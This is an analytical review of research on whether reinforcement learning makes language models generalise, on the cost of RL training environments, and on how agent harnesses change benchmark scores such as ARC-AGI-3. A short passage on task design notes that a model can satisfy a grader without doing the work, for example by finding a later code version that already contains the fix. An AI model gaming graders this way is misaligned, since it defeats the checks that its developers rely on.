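In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. One was a card game in which the model combines four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new values given in the prompt. The other task was navigating city streets, where the model trained with compass directions but had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

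The model had 11 billion weights. In the text version of the card game, RL raised its success rate under the changed rules from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, RL raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. A model that kept answering with compass directions regardless of the prompt would score about as low.

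The RL-trained model still followed the rules in its prompt, which is a modest form of generalisation. The changed tasks closely resembled the training tasks, and 15% is a low score. Chu and colleagues also did some supervised fine-tuning before the RL, because it stabilised the format of the model's answers.

Mathematics offers a harder test, because laboratories have trained on it so heavily and hope that it teaches reasoning in general. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had been through pretraining only, and trained two copies on the same maths problems. One copy learned by RL from the correct answers. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning from solutions that a larger model had written. Its scores, in per cent, were:

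| Test | Before training | After RL on maths | After imitation on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

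Both copies got much better at maths, but only the RL copy kept or improved its other abilities. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 public models that other groups had tuned for reasoning. In many of them, the gains in maths did not transfer to other subjects, and the training method predicted transfer better than model size or family did.

Some of the gains outside maths probably do not come from better reasoning. The planning score rose sixfold under both methods, more than the maths score did. Base models often give badly formatted answers, which a grader marks as wrong, so the maths training may have partly taught the model how to format its answers. The fall to 2.3% on HaluEval also looks more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a loss of knowledge.

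Huan and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference. RL changed the model's choice of words much less than imitation did, and on maths problems it mostly affected logical connectives such as "But" and "So". Imitation changed many words unrelated to the task. However, the gap may be partly due to the training examples rather than the algorithm. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that imitating a stronger model's answers can match or beat RL in some settings, and proposes filtering the examples to narrow the gap.

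### Which subjects gain from training on others

In a larger comparison, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that transfer depended heavily on the subject. They collected problems with checkable answers in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will output, and answering questions about tables. They trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems from each subject, and further copies on all 18,000.

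Scores in maths, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from a different subject. Scores in the other three subjects hardly improved unless the model trained on them directly. Training on other subjects raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones. Training on harder maths could lower scores in other subjects. Compared with ordinary maths training, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on the simple programming problems of HumanEval from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training on a mixture of the subjects did about as well on each subject as training on that subject alone.

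Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model improves so easily at maths, programming and science because its pretraining data already contained a lot of them, and any RL helps bring out that knowledge. The results on logic puzzles fit this explanation. Three other groups had trained the same 7-billion-parameter model mainly on maths or science, and none of their versions scored above 1% on a classic type of grid puzzle. The version whose training included such puzzles scored 39%.

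Maths gains in Qwen models in particular also deserve some distrust. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which random or even deliberately wrong rewards raised Qwen's maths scores, an effect that was much weaker in other model families. A random reward cannot teach mathematics, so it must have brought out ability that was already there. Huan and colleagues also used a Qwen model, so the same effect may partly explain their result.

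### New ability or more reliable ability

If RL mainly brings out what a model already knows, the model should succeed more often on problems it could sometimes solve before, but still fail on those it could never solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

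A small example shows why k, the number of attempts allowed, matters. Suppose a model solves problem A in half its attempts and problem B in 2% of them. Its average success on a single attempt is 26%, but given 128 attempts it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average pass@128 is 96%. If RL then raises its success rate on A to 95% and reduces its rate on B to zero, the single-attempt average rises to about 48%, while pass@128 falls to 50%.

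Yue and colleagues found that in maths, programming and questions about images, RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the models they started from overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL training led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the starting models' lead. The researchers read the starting model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-maths questions it had solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did enable it to solve problems it could not solve before.

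Other results limit the claim. Cheng and colleagues saw the same crossover on AIME at 64 attempts with their 7-billion-parameter model, but their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts tested. On the grid puzzles, both trained models could do more than the starting models. The outcome also depended on how much randomness the testers allowed in the answers. The dispute was still going when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claimed that RL can take a model beyond its base if the tasks come in a suitable order.

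Making an ability reliable can also be very valuable, because a customer who cannot check 128 answers has no use for a model that gets only two of them right. In an industry analysis, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, so 18 months of progress came from later training alone. That training also used new data, so this does not refute Yue and colleagues. Yue and colleagues' finding implies that training on one task can help with another mostly where pretraining has already provided a basis for the improvement.

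### Agents in environments they have not seen

The 2025 experiments mostly used single questions with single answers. Agents have to act over many steps, and a new environment can change what they see and which actions they can take. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five text environments and tested them in all five: WebShop (buying products on a simulated shopping site), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items from the game Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving through a grid). For the 7-billion model, the changes in score, in percentage points, were:

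| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

On average the model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. Fifteen of the 20 transfers were positive, though many were small. The largest was from SearchQA to WebShop, because practice at searching taught the model to look for the key details of a shopping request instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Other training did not produce that habit. The agent trained on household chores kept repeating nearly the same search and never recovered.

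The worst transfer, from BabyAI to WebShop, may be an example of the narrow habits described above. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list and performed poorly without it. But this does not explain why the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

Within a single environment, training on easy tasks carried over very well to hard ones. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The model could also train in further environments with little loss of performance in earlier ones. Training in TextCraft after WebShop brought its TextCraft score to 82.5, slightly better than training in TextCraft alone, and barely changed its WebShop score.

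Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got a more discouraging result with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each copy of the model in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). Training in WebShop cut the model's success rate on ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%. In a second series, they started from a version already trained on sample runs. Each copy's success rate rose by at least 20 points in its own training environment but fell in all three others.

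Training in Sokoban and SciWorld did the least damage in that series, and training in ALFWorld did the most, although household chores are more realistic than pushing boxes around a grid. Liu and colleagues noticed that the less harmful environments had both long descriptions and long plans. Four environments are too few to establish a rule, so they tested the effect of longer descriptions by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall. With this change, the model trained in WebShop in the second series scored 25.8% on ALFWorld, up from 17.0% and above its score before any RL. The added details presumably make it harder for a model to succeed by reacting to surface features.

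One pairing appears in both studies: training in WebShop and testing on ALFWorld. After the training, Llama lost 15 points on ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 2, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 10. Whether the training helped or hurt thus varied with the model and the setup.

As in the 2025 findings, RL generalised well to new tasks of the same kind, and training on a mixture of tasks worked about as well as training on them separately. Cheng and colleagues' observation that transfer depends on the target task also holds for agents. In Xi and colleagues' study, performance on TextCraft and BabyAI improved with almost any training, while performance on SearchQA and ALFWorld improved little. Huan and colleagues saw broad benefits from training on maths, but these did not reappear. It is also less clear that RL protects old skills, since Llama lost many of them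 during further training, although Qwen kept them.

All these agents were small, and most were trained in a single environment, so the experiments do not rule out better transfer in commercial models, which are much larger and trained in many more environments.

### What an RL environment contains and what it costs

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, define an RL environment as the set of actions a model can take together with whatever determines their effects. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. For example, an environment might be a copy of Airbnb with invented listings and working filters. A task could be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a given city on certain dates, and the grader would check the answer. In coding, the environment is usually a software project with a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests.

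Writing good tasks is difficult. A model may satisfy the grader without doing the work, for example by looking up a later version of the project that already contains the bug fix. Tasks also have to be neither too hard nor too easy. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

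Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that build environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor also sell environments, and the laboratories have their own teams. Software engineers build the environments, while specialists such as doctors, lawyers and accountants write the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer. Coding tasks need less human labour. SWE-rebench started from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and used a language model to work out how to install each project. It then kept only the changes that made failing tests pass, which left 21,336 tasks.

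Kourabi and Patel say that a copy of a simple website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Most single tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and buyers pay four or five times the normal price for exclusive use. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, enough to buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

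Computing power costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts the computing cost of using one task at $2,400: 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, cost $480 per training run, and the task is used in five runs. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task would then be a false economy. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells expensive environments, but the calculation holds if its assumptions do.

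Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their computing goes into RL. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever says that companies now use more computing for RL than for pretraining, but he cites only what people say on Twitter. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much computing for later training as for pretraining on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

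### The argument from spending

Some observers treat these purchases as evidence about transfer. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers pay for environments skill by skill, one for using a web browser, another for spreadsheets, and so on.
2. A learner that generalised well would not need this, because it would pick up a new program the way a new employee does.
3. Therefore current models generalise poorly.

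In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that training models on Excel in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they will not, artificial general intelligence is not close. He finds it odd that some people expect artificial general intelligence soon and are also enthusiastic about scaling up reinforcement learning.

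Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". CTech reported that he suspects companies choose their training environments with the public tests in mind, and that he compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at little else.

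The first premise is well supported. The second is much weaker, and there are two good objections to it.

One objection is that training on enough narrow tasks may produce a general skill. Pretraining on a great many varied web pages taught models to translate, summarise and answer trivia questions, which no single page could have done. A reader replying to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that learning how to learn might emerge in the same way from sufficiently diverse environments. If so, buying environments would be a step towards the learner that Patel says is missing.

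There is little evidence so far that training on some tasks improves performance on others. Cheng and colleagues trained models on all six subjects, then tested them on two benchmarks outside the training set, one for following instructions and a mixed one called LiveBench. At 7 billion weights, the broadly trained model did slightly worse on both than a rival trained mostly on science and maths. At 32 billion, it matched the best maths-trained rival on instructions and beat it on LiveBench, by 34.3% to 28.8%, though LiveBench includes maths and programming questions. Among agents, adding a second environment sometimes undid the benefit of the first. Xi and colleagues' model scored 38.3 on WebShop after training in TextCraft, but only 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. However, training a model on two web pages would not have revealed what pretraining can do, and these results are similarly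 weak evidence about a model trained in thousands of environments.

The other objection is that environments can be worth buying even when transfer is good. A company might have a model that completes 80% of spreadsheet tasks through transfer alone and still profit from raising that to 95%, because customers pay for reliability. Good transfer also makes each purchase more valuable, since a task that improves a hundred other skills is worth more than one that improves a single skill. And a developer that plans to spend billions on computing for RL needs tasks to train on.

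The kinds of tasks developers buy are better evidence about transfer than how much they spend. Demand has moved towards office work in products such as Salesforce, even though maths problems are the cheapest tasks to make, since they need no simulated software. If every task helped equally with every other, developers would buy the cheapest ones. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but do not transfer as well to other capabilities. This shift in demand is evidence against perfect transfer, but developers may also have turned away from maths because their models already solve most of the available problems and have little left to learn from them.

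### What would separate the two readings

A developer could settle much of this by leaving one family of environments, such as accounting software, out of training. It would train copies of one model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 other families, giving each copy the same total number of tasks and the same computing power, and then test them all on the accounting software. If training on varied tasks produces general skill, the accounting score should keep rising as the number of families grows. If the model only learns separate skills, the score should stay roughly flat, apart from gains from similar families such as spreadsheets. The same design would show whether a model's hacking skill came from training for it or as a by-product of learning to code.

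It would also help to count how many new tasks each copy needs before it works well in the held-out family. A model might start badly in accounting software but learn it from 20 tasks, where an earlier model needed 2,000. That would be progress towards the learner Patel describes.

If transfer is improving, developers should need to buy fewer training tasks to reach a given standard in each new field. Their total spending could still rise, because they might use the savings to enter more fields. Outsiders could instead look for a fall in the number of tasks bought per field, but neither the laboratories nor their suppliers publish that figure.

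## How much performance depends on the software around the model

Engineers can also raise a system's score without training the model, by changing the software around it (the harness). On one set of 25 unfamiliar games, research teams have reported scores from 13% to 98% for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the harnesses gave the model a method for playing games, while others only kept its earlier reasoning available to it. A method for playing games is task-specific engineering and may be useless on other tasks, but keeping earlier reasoning available should help with almost any long task.

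### The games and how ARC Prize scores them

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game is displayed on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. At each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered so far.

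Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration, keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and reserves another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and deliberately use different rules, so public and semi-private scores cannot be compared. The official leaderboard leaves out public scores. To show how little these scores can mean, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

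The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. A system gets credit only for levels it completes, and the credit depends on how many actions it took:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The human figure is the median among the people who completed the level. ARC Prize explains in its documentation that if this figure is 10 actions, a system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. On the official leaderboard, a completed level always scores at least 4%, because ARC Prize stops a run after five times the human number of actions to save money.

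A system that finishes a level in fewer actions than the human figure earns a little extra credit. The formula treats it as at most 1.15 times as efficient as the human, so if the human figure is 20 actions, finishing in two earns no more than finishing in 17. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but the printed formula squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%. The extra credit can make up for a slow level in the same game, but no game can score above 100%.

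ARC Prize introduced this cap on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*. Until then, it gave no credit for beating the human figure, which it based on the second-best human instead of the median. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky choice early in a level could ruin a player's score under the old rules. Players who easily beat the human figure on every level but one also finished below 100%.

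Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, and the weights total 15. A system that completes the first three levels in as many actions as a person and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. One that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. A low RHAE can therefore mean that a system failed to complete levels or that it took more actions than a person would.

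### One harness, two unseen games

When the benchmark came out, models could hardly play the games. In the official harness, which has no tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest semi-private score, 0.5%.

Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games. It then tested these harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University lets the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, so it does not have to keep every old grid in its prompt. This harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on another game, BP35.

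The foundation concludes that the model can read the grids well enough to win, which seems right, since it won after the harness changed. The foundation also concludes that a harness built for known games does not carry over to unknown ones, but the example is weak evidence for this. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on, so the harness carried over to one unseen game, TR87, and failed on another, BP35. A tool for searching old moves also contains no knowledge of TR87. Two games are too few to show how often the harness would carry over to unseen games.

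### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had finished much longer games, such as Pokémon FireRed, in other harnesses. In July 2026, OpenAI's engineers examined some of the attempts and found a simpler cause of low scores, as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes. The official harness made the model lose earlier information in two ways.

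The model produces private reasoning before each reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its early moves as well.

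OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises an overlong conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced one sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

Neither setting contains any information about the games. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and trains its models to work with them, so they are part of a general harness. They also make the test more like the one people took, since a human tester remembers on move 50 what she was thinking on move 49. In that sense, the official harness can be seen as imposing a handicap that OpenAI removed.

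ARC Prize has a reasonable answer. Its prompt tells the model that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can write down anything it may need later. Deciding what to write down is part of the ability under test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and that a minimal interface shared by all companies allows a fair comparison. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that the low score was not due to its model, and it ran its test on the easier public games.

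### Astra in two harnesses

The foundation has since measured the effect itself on the semi-private games. It ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize reports these scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

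| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The foundation's headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The harnesses differ by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort. The better harness also cost less for the run at maximum effort, $17,332 instead of $26,098. In that run, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels.

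Even Astra's Standard score is far above any model's score in March, and better note-taking seems to be part of the reason. Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it made up for each game. Good notes reduce how much performance a model loses when a harness discards its thinking, though Astra's loss was still considerable.

In the table, the Provider Adapter added 61 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to keep. Compaction, or some other feature of OpenAI's format, probably accounts for much of that gain.

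In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate the effects of the harness's parts by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. In the Standard harness, the model averaged 9%. When Lencevicius replaced the deletion of old messages with summaries, the average rose to 63%. It fell to 36% when he also removed the sentence in the prompt that invites the model to take notes. The full Provider Adapter, which keeps the private reasoning and has no such sentence, reached 72%. Summaries and notes together recovered 86% of the difference between the two harnesses without any retained reasoning. These figures are rough because they rest on one run per game in each configuration, and two runs of the same game in the Standard harness scored 58% and 18%. Lencevicius had also picked games on which the two harnesses were known to differ widely.

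Lencevicius also ran a more controlled test of when forgetting matters. A small OpenAI model played 200 short invented episodes in which it had to use a fact from earlier in the episode. With the full history, it always chose correctly. With a shortened history and no way to see the fact again, it was right in 15 of the 200 episodes, close to the rate for guessing. When it could look the fact up again, it did so and was right in all 200. A small Anthropic model showed the same pattern.

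Memory settings matter so much in ARC-AGI-3 partly because a player cannot return to a finished level to see its rules again, so a forgotten rule may be lost permanently. A coding agent can reopen a file, so the size of the effect in these games is a poor guide to its size in work where the source material stays available.

### Whether later models had practised on similar games

The best score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set, using the foundation's minimal harness, rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. Models may have become much better at working out unfamiliar situations, but developers may also have trained them on artificial games like those in ARC-AGI-3, much as the foundation believes happened with its earlier puzzles.

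The foundation calls such training "domain-specific overfitting" and wants its official leaderboard to discount it, but its report on Astra does not address this. Developers have had examples to copy since July 2025, when the foundation released three games as a preview. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) notes that models whose training data end before the benchmark's public release score at most 30% in the basic harness. That fits the suspicion that newer models benefit from such training, but the models with earlier data are also older and weaker in general.

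The design of the games makes this kind of preparation harder than it was for the earlier ARC puzzles. The benchmark's developers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. A company could still generate thousands of games that reward exploring, guessing the goal and planning, and a model trained on them might learn a general habit of doing all three. Whether that counted as transfer would depend on how many other kinds of task the habit carried over to.

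The games in DiG-bench, which appeared in August 2026, use short strings of letters, numbers and symbols instead of coloured grids. Zeng and colleagues report that Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort in a basic harness. Astra came out only weeks after DiG-bench, so specific training on it is unlikely. However, players must discover hidden rules in both DiG-bench and ARC-like games, so practice on ARC-like games could also improve performance on DiG-bench.

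This doubt affects the comparison between harnesses less than it affects the scores. Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so its training alone cannot explain why it scored 36 points higher in one than in the other. Training on similar games could explain why the higher score was so close to 100%.

### One agent, three environments and one instruction

Rodionov asked whether a harness can improve on several kinds of task without task-specific changes. He built an agent on Codex and ran it unchanged on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, 106 text mazes from the AGI Maze benchmark, and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. He repeated nearly every test three times.

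The agent came in two versions that differed in a single instruction. The Baseline instruction was to keep working until the task was complete. The Stop-and-report instruction was to continue while the model could proceed confidently, and to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. A short script, not a person, answered these reports by reminding the model of its goal and suggesting that it reread the task description.

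This small change raised the ARC-AGI-3 score in all four combinations of model and effort, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. In the mazes, it raised the score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the eighth. On Terminal-Bench, the change in score ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points, with no clear direction. Rodionov had developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 without using the maze scores, so the gain in the mazes shows that a general improvement can carry over to tasks it wasn't developed on. Stop-and-report used more computation in every comparison on the games and mazes, by 2% to 52%.

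Rodionov then compared the general agent with one he had built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent files its observations by level and attempt, requires the model to keep a written account of the game's rules, and uses a script to decide when to restart after a loss. It contains no rules or solutions for any game. The general agent had the same information about the games and could organise its files in the same way, but it had to devise that system itself.

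To find out how much one piece of this control was worth, he added only the scripted restart to Stop-and-report. The task description already told the model to restart after losing and otherwise to avoid restarting. In the new version, the script did this instead. The mean scores on the public games, in per cent, were:

| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted restart | Specialised agent |
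|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The scripted restart recovered between 34% and 60% of the specialised agent's lead over Stop-and-report. The model already had the rule about restarting, so the script must have done more than supply it. The script may have applied the rule more reliably, and it may also have led the model to use more computation at the right moments. Rodionov says his experiments cannot separate these two effects.

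According to his cost figures, the version with the scripted restart used about three times as much computation as Stop-and-report when both ran GPT-5.5 at high effort, so the extra computation could explain a large part of its 11-point gain. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, it gained 7 points with only 11% more computation, so extra computation is a less convincing explanation for the stronger model's gain, though still a possible one.

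The general agent also relied on some task-specific work, even though its code was unchanged. For ARC-AGI-3, someone had written a page explaining that the game has levels, that certain actions usually mean up, down, left and right, and that the model should look at pictures of the grid as well as the numbers. Players on the official leaderboard get none of this information. Writing such a page takes far less work than building a specialised agent, but someone has to write a new one for each environment.

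### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema, in which the model writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness runs the program against the record of past moves and reports every wrong prediction. Once the predictions match the record, the harness can use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves without taking any actions in the real game. It then plays the sequence one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

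In the Schema harness, the model writes the program for each game, but people designed the procedure. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Schema cleared all 25 public games and scored 99.2%, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. Across four combinations of model and effort, Schema beat the developers' coding harnesses by 34 to 41 points. The researchers also removed parts of Schema one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on ten of the hardest games. The full harness scored 72.9%. It scored 52.4% without the move-by-move check and 58.8% with a prose description instead of a program.

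Schema improved Astra's results on DiG-bench and a large maze game as well as on ARC-AGI-3, so it generalizes to some extent. But all three benchmarks have hidden rules that a program can capture and a computer can simulate, and few jobs have rules like that.

GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort has now played the same 25 public games in enough harnesses for a direct comparison:

| Harness | Score | Tested by |
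|---|---|---|
| Official minimal harness | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| The same with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Codex | 62.3% | Zeng and colleagues |
| General agent built on Codex (Baseline) | 89.6% | Rodionov |
| Schema | 96.7% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Specialised agent built on Codex | 97.9% | Rodionov |

The teams tested under different conditions. Rodionov, for example, allowed 1,500 actions per level, while the official rules stop a system after five times the number of actions humans took. Such differences may explain why two general set-ups built on Codex scored 27 points apart. Even so, most of the improvement did not require a harness with a method made for games. Retained reasoning, compaction, files, the ability to run code and a page of description raised the model's score from 13% to about 90%, and the purpose-built harnesses added the last 7 or 8 points.

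Extra software does not always help. Lencevicius mentions a competitor in the foundation's 2026 contest who added one layer at a time to a popular open harness. Almost every layer left the score at or below its starting point, within the normal variation between runs.

### Engineering and coding tasks

The harness may matter less for work with documents and code than it does for games. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PLE* with 85 tasks from electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. In one task, the agent has to correct a cost estimate for drainage works against the construction plans and write a memo with the new total. In another, it has to route cables, pipes and sprinklers through the ceiling of a hall with 128 equipment cabinets. Each task comes with an average of about 60 files, some out of date or irrelevant.

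Claude Opus 5.5 ran three times in each of seven public harnesses. Its average score ranged from 47.3% in Pi to 50.6% in Claude Code. That difference is barely larger than chance variation, since the three runs in Claude Code alone scored 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6%. The harness affected the price much more. OpenCode cost about $13 per task and Codex $35, although their scores were less than two points apart.

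The small effect is consistent with the results from the games. All seven harnesses are general agents that can open files and run code. None discards the model's memory as ARC Prize's minimal harness does, and none was built for engineering. The experiment shows that the choice among well-made general harnesses matters little for this work, but not how much worse the model would do in a bare interface or how much better in a specialised one.

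Han and colleagues conclude that the model matters far more than the harness, because the best and worst models are about 50 points apart, while the choice of harness typically changes a model's score by only 3 points. The 50-point gap depends on including much older models such as Llama 4 Maverick, and the best five models are within 8 points of each other. Astra, which ran only in Codex, scored 48.3%, which is higher than Opus 5.5's score in some harnesses and lower than its score in others.

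Results for coding agents are similar. Stop-and-report hardly changed scores on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 84% and 87% with both versions of Rodionov's agent. Rodionov also cites Bandel and colleagues, who compared five general agents and five models on six benchmarks. Among commercial models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of agent, though the agent still made a difference. Lencevicius cites a study by Fan and colleagues that compared five ways for coding agents to handle long histories. The method mattered mainly when the model could hold little text at once, and making deleted material available again did not improve accuracy.

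Some harness work in coding only helps the agent submit its work in a form the benchmark can grade. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about harnesses that models write themselves, gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Agents often saved their changes in a way that left the grader with an empty submission, and adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. The agents had already fixed those bugs, so the check only allowed their fixes to be graded, but an engineer had to know how the grader worked to write it.

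### Whether stronger models need less harness work

In Rodionov's results, the specialised agent's lead over Stop-and-report shrank from 18 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort to 7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. At first sight, this fits what many researchers expect, which is that specialised harnesses will lose their value as models improve because a capable model should work out useful procedures for itself.

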